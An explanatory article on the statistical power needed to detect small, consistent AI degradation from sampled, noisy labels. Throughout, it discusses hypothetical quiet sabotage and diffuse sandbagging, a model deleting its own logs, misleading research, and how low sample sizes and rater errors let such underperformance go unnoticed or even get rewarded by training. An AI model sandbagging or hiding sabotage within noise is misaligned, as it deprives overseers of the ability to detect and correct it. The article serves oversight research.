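# Statistical power to detect small, consistent misbehaviour by AI systems under noisy evaluation

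## Low-stakes tasks, labelled episodes and quiet sabotage

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists. It matters for the oversight of AI systems when a system does many small tasks and people check only some of them. The system's work may become slightly worse across all its tasks because of a software fault or, in principle, because the system is holding back on purpose. If the drop is small, each poor piece of work looks like the mistakes the system has always made, and only the proportion of mistakes changes. The chance of detecting the drop depends on its size, how many pieces of work people check, and how often the checkers are wrong.

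The running example is an invented company that has an AI system do 1,000 small tasks a day, such as minor bug fixes. Each complete task is an episode, which is either good or failed. An honest model, meaning one that works as well as it can, fails 10% of episodes, and a degraded model fails 12%. Degradation, written δ, is the rise in the true failure rate compared with an honest model of the same ability, here 2 percentage points. Raters examine a random 200 of the day's episodes and label each one good or failed. They make mistakes, labelling 70% of failed episodes and 10% of good ones as failed, but for now we assume that every label is correct.

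On most days, an overseer learns rather little from 200 labels. The honest model averages 20 failures among them and the degraded model 24, but both counts vary from day to day. An exact binomial calculation gives the honest model 24 or more failures on about one day in five, and the degraded model 20 or fewer on about 23% of days. A count of 22 has about an 8% chance under either model.

### The low-stakes setting

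One day's ignorance would not matter much if the errors did little harm and someone corrected them in time. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), called such a setting low-stakes in 2021. In this setting, people care very little about any small number of decisions, but they do care about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

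Retraining limits the harm in a low-stakes setting. Developers need not foresee every tricky situation, because they can train the system on the decisions that come up. If the inputs change, the system may do badly until training on new data shifts its behaviour, but that loss stays small because each decision has low stakes. (Christiano also gave a formal bound on the total loss, which belongs with the discussion of retraining speed.) This works only if AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources before training catches up with them. Training also pushes a system only towards whatever its objective rewards. Christiano chose the setting because it isolates the problem of finding a good objective.

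He also warned that "low-stakes" does not mean "safe". In a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny pieces, AI systems could still do enormous damage if humans could not understand what each piece was doing. Things would get worse gradually, with no single shock for people to react to.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes setting to an AI agent that does research inside an offline datacentre. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular deployment. The agent runs for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The argument is roughly that training holds the agent's errors to a small fraction of cases,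 that continued training during deployment stops that fraction from rising, and that effective sabotage would take more bad actions within one run than the fraction allows.

In the same work, Buhl and colleagues note that this could fail because an agent might sabotage research over long periods with statements that mislead without being technically false. Developers may need other methods to catch "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors". Buhl and colleagues do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques. They derive their bound on the error rate from claims about training, not from counting failures. Anyone using labels to check that the rate had stayed below the bound would face the same problem as the overseer trying to detect a 2-point difference with 200 verdicts.

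### One flagrant act and a small shift in a rate

Quiet sabotage here means deliberate degradation in which each act could pass for an ordinary mistake. AI companies already treat something close to it as a separate risk. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, begins the pathways in its sabotage risk report with "diffuse sandbagging" on safety-relevant research, meaning underperformance spread thinly over much work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the pathways in its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, where "targeted sabotage" of the same research has a separate entry. The pathways are possible risks rather than incidents that Anthropic found. In an earlier review, METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

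The two pathways call for different kinds of inspection, as the running example shows. Suppose that a model does something no honest model would do, such as deleting the log of its own actions, in 1% of the day's 1,000 episodes, or ten a day. A random sample of 200 episodes will include at least one of these ten with a probability of about 89%. One is enough to detect the misbehaviour, provided that the rater recognises it, because an honest model would never do it.

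The degraded model produces twice as many bad episodes, or 20 extra failures a day, but no single failure reveals the degradation. An average sample contains 24 failures, 20 of which would have happened anyway, so any one of them has a five-in-six chance of being ordinary. A rater could study all 24 carefully and still be unable to tell which are which. The evidence is the number of failures, which has to be compared with how much that number would vary for an honest model.

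Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two accidental faults that differed in how easy they were to detect. A misconfiguration on 25 August 2025 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and a single such answer shows that something is broken. Another bug, introduced on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse without such an obvious sign. Even if all of those requests had failed, the overall failure rate would have risen by less than 0.8 percentage points.

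Users complained in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation, its evaluations did not capture the problem, and it did not open an investigation until late August. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers began to make the problem worse, and at the peak the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in an hour. Engineers resolved the character bug with a rollback after 8 days and deployed a fix for the routing bug after 30. The two bugs differed in more than visibility, so visibility may not account for the whole difference in time. Still, Anthropic concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

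### Standard error, significance level and power

Toss a fair coin 100 times and you will seldom get exactly 50 heads. Do it again and again, and the counts scatter, with roughly seven in ten of them between 45 and 55. The standard error is the typical size of that scatter in an estimate, in this case 5 percentage points. For scores that can only be pass or fail, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

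√( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the observed share and n the number of scored items. With a failure rate of 10% and 200 labels this comes to √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The drop that the overseer is looking for is 2 points. An ordinary day's scatter is thus slightly larger than the entire effect, and since n sits under a square root, halving the scatter takes four times as many labels.

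Even if raters labelled all 1,000 episodes, the standard error would be 0.95 points. The overseer wants to know the model's underlying failure rate, and an honest model's observed rate varies by chance from one set of episodes to another. Miller similarly treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions.

The formula also assumes that episodes succeed or fail independently, which they often do not. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and got 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping of questions by passage, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. A company whose 200 labelled bug fixes all came from a handful of codebases could likewise think its estimate far more precise than it was.

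The overseer sets a threshold in advance and raises an alarm if the failure rate in the sample reaches it. The significance level is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. The example sets it at 5% and uses a one-sided test, because only a rise in failures matters. If the sample's failure rate follows a normal distribution, which is a fair approximation at this sample size, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above 10%. That is 13.5%, or 27 failures in 200.

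*Product and Process Comparisons*, a chapter of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through an example with nearly the same numbers. A factory has changed how it processes silicon wafers. In the past, at most 10% were defective; of 200 wafers made the new way, 26 are. The apparent rise to 13% is bigger than the one in the running example, but 13% is only 1.41 standard errors above the old rate, so it does not trigger an alarm. NIST notes that the new process may still be worse, but the factory would need more evidence to conclude that it is.

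A test's power is the chance that it raises an alarm when a degradation of a given size is present. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on experiments in language processing, defines it similarly and adds that larger effects need fewer samples. The target in the running example is 80%. With one day's labels, the degraded model crosses the 13.5% line about 26% of the time, according to the normal approximation. An exact calculation moves the line to 28 failures, where the false alarm rate is 4.3% and power is 22%. A model that failed 20% of its episodes would cross the same line on 99% of days. Calling a monitoring scheme powerful therefore only makes sense if we say what size of drop it is meant to catch.

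Suppose the overseer initially sees a 10% chance that the model has degraded by 2 points. Given these numbers, an alarm on a single day should raise that to about 36%, while a day without an alarm should lower it only to about 8%. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of honesty because most days would pass without one either way.

Differences of this size are also hard to detect in ordinary model testing, even with much larger samples. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand items is frequently within the noise. That comparison is harder in one respect, because both models' scores are noisy, whereas the overseer here is assumed to know the honest rate of 10%, which it would not know in practice.

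### Detecting a drop, naming its cause and removing it

An overseer who suspects quiet sabotage needs to know whether the labels can show a rise in the failure rate, whether anyone can identify the cause, and whether training will bring the rate back down. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, and in the accidental cases the answers differed.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026, when users complained that the company's coding tool had become worse. One cause was a new line in the system prompt (the instructions sent to the model with every request) telling the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations after the complaints, one showed a 3% drop for both models they tested. Anthropic gives neither the number of tasks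 nor a standard error, so a reader cannot judge how large the drop was relative to the noise.

The engineers identified the cause by removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. Performance recovered when they took out the line that had lowered it. Quiet sabotage can't be identified by such a simple comparison. A rise in the failure rate from 10% to 12% may come from harder tasks, a software fault, a less able model or a model that is holding back, and the failure count would be the same in each case.

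A developer can remove a fault without knowing its cause if there is an earlier configuration to go back to. In 2025 Anthropic suspected that a compiler bug was affecting Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the bug on that model, but it reversed the change as a precaution. When the fault lies in what the model has learned to do, the developer may have no clean version to restore, and the low-stakes argument relies on retraining instead.

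Retraining has an advantage over testing because it doesn't have to wait for an alarm. Each label on a failed episode can change the model slightly, so training could in principle remove a drop in performance that no test had yet detected. But if raters consistently pass sabotaged work as good, training on their verdicts rewards the sabotage, and even a known drop could persist. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human judgement to average out over the course of training, but they worry about systematic errors.

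## Sample size when every label is correct

With 200 labels, the overseer in the running example catches the degraded model only about a quarter of the time. More labels would reduce the scatter, and the overseer can calculate in advance how many are needed. We again assume that every label is correct and that the overseer knows the honest failure rate is exactly 10%.

### When the honest failure rate is known

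The alarm threshold must lie between 10% and 12%. As before, a 5% significance level puts it 1.645 standard errors above 10%. In a normal distribution, 80% of results lie above a point 0.842 standard errors below the average, so 80% power requires the threshold to be at least 0.842 standard errors below 12%.

With only 200 labels these two distances add up to far more than the 2 points between the rates. Both shrink as the labels accumulate, and the sample is large enough once they just fit into the gap:

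δ = 1.645 × √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ) + 0.842 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n )

Here p₀ is the honest failure rate, p₁ the degraded one, δ the difference between them and n the number of labels. Solving for n, and writing z_α and z_β for the two multipliers so that other significance levels and powers can take their place, gives

n = [ ( z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / δ ]²

which is also the one-sided formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*. For 10% against 12% the part in square brackets is (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.325) / 0.02, or about 38.3, and its square is about 1,470. At 200 labels a day, that takes a little over a week. The threshold then sits at about 11.3%, or 166 failures, while the honest model averages 147 failures and the degraded one 176.

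NIST applies the formula to a product line with a 10% defect rate, where the manager wants to detect a rise to 20%. The manager wants 90% power, which is higher than in the running example, but needs only about 102 items because the rise is five times as large.

The formula relies on the normal approximation, so its answers are slightly off. NIST cites a textbook correction that adds 1/δ items, which would be 50 here. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar approximation with an exact calculation and reports that a sample meant to give 80% power gave 79.5%. Errors of that size hardly matter next to the uncertainty about the failure rates themselves.

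The choice of a 5% significance level and 80% power matters more. According to Naqvi and colleagues, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed 80% power as a default for behavioural research, reasoning that a false positive is about four times as serious as a miss. An overseer might well think that missing sabotage is worse than opening an unnecessary investigation. Raising the power to 95% while keeping the 5% significance level takes about 2,640 labels. With 95% power and a 20% significance level, about 1,550 labels would be enough, but one in five tests of an honest model would raise an alarm.

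### When both rates have to be measured

Now suppose that nobody knows the honest rate and the overseer has to estimate it from a second sample, taken from a model that is known to be honest. Both estimates are noisy, and the variance of a difference (the square of its standard error) is the sum of the two variances. For two samples of equal size, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart surgeons, give a formula whose one-sided version is

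n = [ ( z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / δ ]²

where n is now the number of labels from each model and p̄ is the average of the two rates, here 11%. The average appears because, if nothing has changed, both samples come from a model with a single failure rate, and pooling them gives the best estimate of it.

The comparison requires about 3,025 labels from each model, or 6,050 in total, which is roughly four times the earlier figure. The extra noise in the comparison roughly doubles the number of labels needed from each model, and labelling two samples doubles the total again.

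| Rise from a 10% failure rate | Labels needed if the honest rate is known | Labels needed from each model if both rates are measured |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 540 |
| 2 points | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| 1 point | 5,730 | 11,620 |
| 0.5 points | 22,590 | 45,500 |

Halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, because detecting a rise half as large requires half the standard error. In the table the factor is slightly below four (3.9 between 2 points and 1 point) because the failure count also varies slightly less for a model that fails 11% of the time than for one that fails 12% of the time.

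A company that already has a large stock of labels from an honest model is between the two cases. With ten old labels for every new one, it would need about 1,630 new labels and 16,300 old ones. This costs more than two equal samples if the company has to pay for all the labels, but less if the old labels already exist and still reflect how an honest model would do on today's tasks. Running both models on the same tasks can also reduce the number of labels needed.

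### The smallest drop that a sample can reveal

Often the number of labels is fixed, by a budget or by the length of an existing test, and the useful question is what the sample could have detected. Rearranging the formula for a known baseline gives

δ = ( z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / √n

Because p₁ is p₀ plus δ, δ appears on both sides of the equation and can be found by trying values until the two sides agree. Setting p₁ equal to p₀ on the right gives a quick approximation of 2.49 standard errors, which is a little too low.

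The result is the minimum detectable effect. In the running example, it is 5.7 points with one day's 200 labels, so the failure rate would have to rise by more than half before the overseer could reliably notice it. The minimum falls to just over 2 points with a week's 1,400 labels and to 1 point with 30 days' labels. With a full year's 73,000 labels, it would still be 0.28 points, or nearly three extra failures a day.

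The name is slightly misleading, because the overseer will sometimes detect smaller drops by luck and will miss a drop of exactly this size one time in five. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as the power calculation in reverse and recommends it for test suites whose size is already fixed. It also recommends adding a margin, because the variance estimate usually comes from a small pilot and is uncertain.

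### Graded scores

Raters may give marks instead of a verdict of good or failed. The calculation is then simpler, because a single standard deviation, σ, describes how widely the marks vary between episodes. If σ is the same for both models and the overseer knows the honest average,

n = [ ( z_α + z_β ) σ / δ ]²

and if both averages have to be measured, each sample must be twice this size. Only the ratio of δ to σ matters. Suppose that marks run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and that degradation lowers the average by 2 marks. About 620 labels would be enough. Pass-or-fail labels are the special case where σ is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.3 at a 10% failure rate, and the formula then gives about 1,390, close to the 1,470 found above.

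The ratio also explains why a clinical trial can succeed with a few dozen patients. Hickey and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial of watermelon extract for high blood pressure, with an expected fall of 7 mmHg and a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The effect is 0.7 standard deviations, so 33 patients in each group are enough. By contrast, a rise in failure rate from 10% to 12% is 0.07 standard deviations.

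Marks reduce the number of labels needed only if the degradation affects the marks. If a sabotaged bug fix looks as tidy as an honest one and loses marks only when it fails, the extra detail in the marks may add noise.

### Several episodes from the same task

All these figures assume that the labelled episodes are independent. But if the 200 episodes are ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, a hard task will produce several failures and an easy one none, so each further label from a task partly repeats what the overseer learned from the earlier ones.

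Statisticians measure the overlap with the within-task correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two attempts at the same task are no more alike than any other two episodes, and 1 if all attempts at a task succeed or fail together. The required sample grows by a factor known as the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of episodes from each task. With ten episodes per task and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the overseer needs about 4,100 labels instead of 1,470. A correlation of 0.2 would arise here if the tasks had failure rates of their own that varied around 10% with a standard deviation of about 13 points.

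The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect. The 200 labels from 20 tasks provide as much information as about 71 independent labels, so the smallest detectable drop is nearly 10 points, compared with 5.7 for 200 independent labels.

Labelling more attempts at the same tasks soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.2, ten episodes from one task are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of them is worth more than five. A company with fewer than 294 different tasks could never reach the equivalent of 1,470 independent episodes. Naqvi and colleagues point out that the number of groups usually matters more than the number of people or items in each. If the overseer has the choice, it should label one episode from each of many tasks.

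Miller reports standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an allowance for grouping. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the first to the second. It is about 1.2 for RACE-H and 9.3 for DROP, both reading tests. For MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages, it is about 3.5, which implies a correlation of 0.28. The 0.2 in the example is therefore plausible, though a company would have to estimate its own value.

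Grouping also makes published figures hard to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, so the share of responses that were harmful also matters. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number that were harmful, so readers cannot calculate that share. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were bad, which suggests that responses to the same prompt were not independent.

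### When a sample contains no failures

A different calculation applies to acts that an honest model would never commit, such as deleting its own logs. Suppose the overseer examines n episodes and finds no such act. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the largest p for which that chance is at least 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this bound is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

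A clean day of 200 labels therefore only shows that the rate is probably below 1.5%, which still allows 15 such acts among the day's 1,000 episodes. After a clean week the bound is 0.2%. Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper bound is 0.57%. A tester needs about 3,000 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of a clean result when the true rate is one in a thousand.

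Kaur also warns that such a bound holds only for the kind of prompt in the test. We can't infer anything about deployment from a clean result unless we assume something about how test prompts relate to real requests. The overseer in the running example avoids this problem by sampling at random from the deployed model's work.

The rule of three does not help detect a raised rate of ordinary-looking errors, because an honest model's sample contains failures too. Detecting such a rise takes far more labels than detecting an unmistakable act. If a model commits an unmistakable act in 2% of episodes, 80 labels give an 80% chance of seeing it at least once, whereas detecting a 2-point rise in ordinary failures takes 1,470. At a rate of 0.5%, the unmistakable act takes about 320 labels, and a 0.5-point rise in ordinary failures takes about 22,590. Halving the rate roughly doubles the number of labels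 needed for the unmistakable act and quadruples the number needed for an equal rise in ordinary failures.

### Test sizes and power in AI evaluation

Published evaluations of language models seldom give readers enough information to do these calculations. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Miller (2024) gave a sample-size formula for evaluations. In his example, which used reasonable but invented variances, detecting a 3-point difference between two models that answer the same questions took 969 questions. He suggested that new tests should have at least 1,000.

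Many well-known tests are smaller. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 problems. If a model were known to fail 10% of such problems, the smallest rise in failure rate that a test of this size could reliably detect would be about 6.3 percentage points. If both models' rates were measured on separate samples of 500 problems, it would be 5.2 points.

Kaur calculated the power of eight safety test suites to detect a halving of the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100, and was 22.6% for AdvBench. For 80% power, a tester would need about 3,680 prompts for each model. The harm rates are Kaur's assumptions, and the suites do not all measure the same thing (one tests whether models refuse harmless requests), so the percentages reflect the size of the suites more than their quality. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites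 had adequate power. Kaur also stresses that a suite too small to compare two models may still be large enough to put an upper bound on one model's harm rate. Seven of the eight had at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are also difficult to test because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

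The same formula works for whole runs if each run's score is treated as a graded score. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a typical value in Bjarnason and colleagues' results, a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. These figures account only for variation between attempts at the same 500 tasks, and a different set of tasks would add more. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which also compared coding agents, detecting the effect of a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart took between 39 and 113.

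Researchers rarely do anything like that many. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), Zeng, Lan and colleagues examined methods that improve an agent by repeatedly rewriting its prompts, notes or tools and keeping the versions that score higher. Across 171 results they collected from nine papers, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only 6 were averages over more than one run of the method. Zeng and colleagues then measured the variance with over a thousand runs and concluded that detecting a 3.4-point margin takes between 5 and 23 runs of each method, depending on the benchmark. A quarter of the published margins were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a 1.2-point margin on the noisiest benchmark would take 181 runs of each method.

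On that benchmark, comparing four methods using one run of each would identify the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The same noise also affected choices made within the methods. When Zeng and colleagues used one attempt at each task to choose the better of two versions of an agent's instructions, they chose correctly 49.7% of the time, although some versions really were better.

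Some published gains were much larger, between 10 and 40 points, and a single run can detect a gain of that size. Zeng and colleagues traced most of them to shortcuts in the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

Public leaderboard comparisons have similar problems. In *evalci*'s re-analysis of one public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* showed in 2020 that many standard language test sets were too small to reliably detect the improvements that papers claimed on them. A model's score on a test of a few hundred items can therefore stay the same even if its performance has dropped by 2 points, and a developer who wants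 to rule out such a drop needs thousands of labels.

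## Random label errors and disagreement between raters

The sample sizes above assume that raters are never wrong. In the running example, raters flag only 70% of failed episodes (their sensitivity) and wrongly flag 10% of good ones (their false-alarm rate). We assume for now that these errors are random, so every failed episode has a 70% chance of being flagged and every good one has a 10% chance, whichever model produced it. Faults that most raters miss would break this assumption.

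### How label errors shrink a drop

Suppose raters flag 70% of failures and wrongly flag 10% of good episodes. If the honest model fails in 10 of every 100 episodes, raters flag 7 of the failures and 9 of the 90 good episodes on average, for a total of 16. If the degraded model fails in 12 of every 100, they flag 8.4 failures and 8.8 good episodes, for a total of 17.2. The rater errors therefore shrink a 2-point rise in the failure rate to a 1.2-point rise in the share of episodes flagged.

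This happens because each extra failure takes the place of a good episode. It adds 0.7 of a flag on average and removes the 0.1 of a flag that the good episode would have attracted. The difference, 0.6, is the label discrimination, J, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for raters who flag good and failed episodes equally often. In general,

q = f + Jp

where p is the true failure rate, q the share of episodes that raters flag, and f the false-alarm rate. If f and J are the same for two models, the gap between their flagged shares is J times the gap between their true failure rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both use this equation for AI models that grade other models' answers, but it holds for any rater who gives one of two verdicts.

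The sample-size formula for a known baseline still works, with flagged shares in place of failure rates:

n = [ ( z_α √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + z_β √(q₁(1 − q₁)) ) / (Jδ) ]²

For 16.0% against 17.2%, the part in square brackets is (1.645 × 0.367 + 0.842 × 0.377) / 0.012, or about 76.7, and its square is about 5,890. That is four times the 1,470 labels that perfect raters would need. At 200 labels a day, the overseer waits 29 days instead of a little over a week. The power of a single day's test falls from about 26% to 13%. The smallest drop that one day's labels can reliably reveal rises from 5.7 to 11.3 points, which would require the failure rate to more than double.

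Most of the increase comes from the smaller gap. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it grows by a factor of 1/J², or 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because a share near 16% varies more from sample to sample than a share near 10%. This second factor depends heavily on the kind of mistake raters make.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | J | Flagged share, honest and degraded | Labels needed |
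|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 10.0% and 12.0% | 1,470 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.7 | 7.0% and 8.4% | 2,180 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.9 | 19.0% and 20.8% | 3,010 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.6 | 16.0% and 17.2% | 5,890 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.3 | 23.0% and 23.6% | 30,600 |

If the company's raters stopped flagging good work, the number of labels needed would fall to 2,180. If they instead caught every failure but still flagged 10% of good work, it would fall only to 3,010, even though J would be higher than in the first case. False alarms matter so much because nine episodes in ten are good, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags. With a J of 0.6, the number of labels needed could range from about 2,570 (60% sensitivity and no false alarms) to 10,680 (every failure caught, but 40% of good work flagged). The 1/J² rule is therefore a rough guide, and the formula with both error rates is safer.

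Medical researchers face the same problem when software reads patient records to decide whether an event happened. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial with 2,512 patients that measures whether doctors discussed the goals of care. Without classification errors, the trial could detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points between its two groups. With 80% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate (again a J of 0.6), the detectable difference stayed below 10 points, and is about 9.2 by the formula for two measured rates. The loss is smaller than in the running example because about a third of these patients had the event, so the errors changed the variance less.

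Random label errors reduce power but don't make false alarms about an honest model more frequent, provided that the overseer sets the threshold from the flagged share. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* makes the equivalent point about epidemiology, where errors that affect all groups equally lower power but should leave the false-positive rate unchanged in simple cases. If the overseer forgot about label errors and kept the old threshold of 13.5%, the honest model would set off an alarm on more than four days in five, because its flagged share averages 16%.

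### Estimating the true failure rate

The overseer may want to report a failure rate instead of a flagged share. Rearranging the equation gives

p = (q − f) / J

which turns 16.0% back into 10% and 17.2% back into 12%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI evaluation.

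The correction removes the bias in the estimate but does not restore the lost power. Dividing by J increases the gap from 1.2 points to 2 and the standard error of a day's estimate from 2.6 points to 4.3, so the gap is 0.46 standard errors both before and after the correction, compared with 0.94 for perfect labels. Fiedler shows that no method that applies one set of rater error rates to several models can avoid the factor of 1/J.

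So far we have assumed that the overseer knows the raters' error rates exactly. In practice, it has to estimate them from episodes it has already classified by a more reliable method. Suppose that specialists identify 100 failed and 100 good episodes, and the ordinary raters then label them. The standard error would be 4.6 percentage points for the sensitivity and 3 percentage points for the false-alarm rate.

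Uncertainty in the estimated error rates carries through to the corrected failure rate. In a month with 5,890 labels, of which 17.2% are flagged, the corrected failure rate is 12%. Its standard error would be 0.8 percentage points if the error rates were known exactly, but with the calibration above it is 4.6 points, giving a 95% interval of about 3% to 21%. Reporting only the smaller standard error would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

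Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because good episodes are common. The calibration would be more precise with about five times as many good episodes as failed ones, for the same total effort. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes allocating calibration labels adaptively to shorten the interval.

Two recent papers show how to include uncertainty about error rates in the final estimate. One of them, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), used an automated classifier to estimate what share of 65,704 pairs of review items were similar. In a calibration set, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers redrew both rates in each of 10,000 simulations and took the confidence interval from the spread of the results. Flagged shares below 3.2% would have produced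 negative estimates, which the researchers set to zero.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the results of two experimental conditions separately and used 200,000 random draws to represent the uncertainty in both error rates. It did not assume 100% sensitivity, even where the calibration set contained no missed cases. The interval for the difference between the conditions included zero, and the researchers concluded that the corrected result could not support a headline claim.

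Comparing two models can avoid much of this. If the same raters label both models' work and make the same kinds of error on both, the false-alarm rate cancels when the overseer subtracts one flagged share from the other. Only the uncertainty in J remains, and it affects the size of the estimated drop, not whether there is one. With the calibration above, it would add a standard error of 0.2 points to an estimated drop of 2 points. Measuring both flagged shares takes about 11,890 labels per model, compared with 3,025 if the labels were perfect.

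The cancellation fails if raters' error rates differ between the two models. Fiedler tested this with an automated judge and two models whose accuracy on a set of biology questions was known. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge was much worse at assessing its answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for the second model. The raw verdicts put the first model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the second model's error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this falsely confident result, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

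Much smaller differences would matter in the running example. If raters became slightly stricter and their false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 11.3%, an honest model's flagged share would rise to 17.2%, the same as the degraded model's. If raters instead caught only 60% of the degraded model's failures, its flagged share would be 16.0% and the labels would no longer show the drop.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

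Measuring J requires episodes whose true status is known. It is easier to have two raters label the same episodes and count how often they agree. Published evaluations often report this percentage agreement, but very different raters can produce the same percentage.

In the running example, both raters flag a failed episode with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and both pass it with probability 0.3 × 0.3, so they agree on 58% of failures. A similar calculation gives 82% agreement on good episodes. Since one episode in ten is a failure, they agree on 79.6% of episodes overall.

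Two raters who each catch only 30% of failures, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, would also agree on 79.6% of episodes overall. They agree on a failed episode with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, which is again 58%, because missing the same failure counts as agreement. But their J is only 0.2, and they would need about 41,200 labels to reveal the 2-point drop, seven times as many as the raters in the running example.

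Cohen's kappa, written κ, allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement that would occur if each rater flagged the same share of episodes as before but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the running example, each rater flags 16% of episodes, so C is 0.16² + 0.84², or 73.1%, and κ is 0.24. For the raters who catch only 30% of failures, C is 78.9% and κ is 0.03. Kappa separates these two groups where percentage agreement could not.

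Kappa also has a fairly direct connection to sample size. If two raters have the same error rates and make their errors independently, then

κ = J² p(1 − p) / ( q(1 − q) )

The right-hand side is the true variance of the failures, multiplied by J² and divided by the variance of the flags. Label errors multiply the required sample size by almost exactly the inverse of this ratio. For a kappa of 0.24, the inverse gives 4.1 times as many labels as perfect raters would need, and the full calculation gave 4.0. For a kappa of 0.03, the two figures are 29 and 28.

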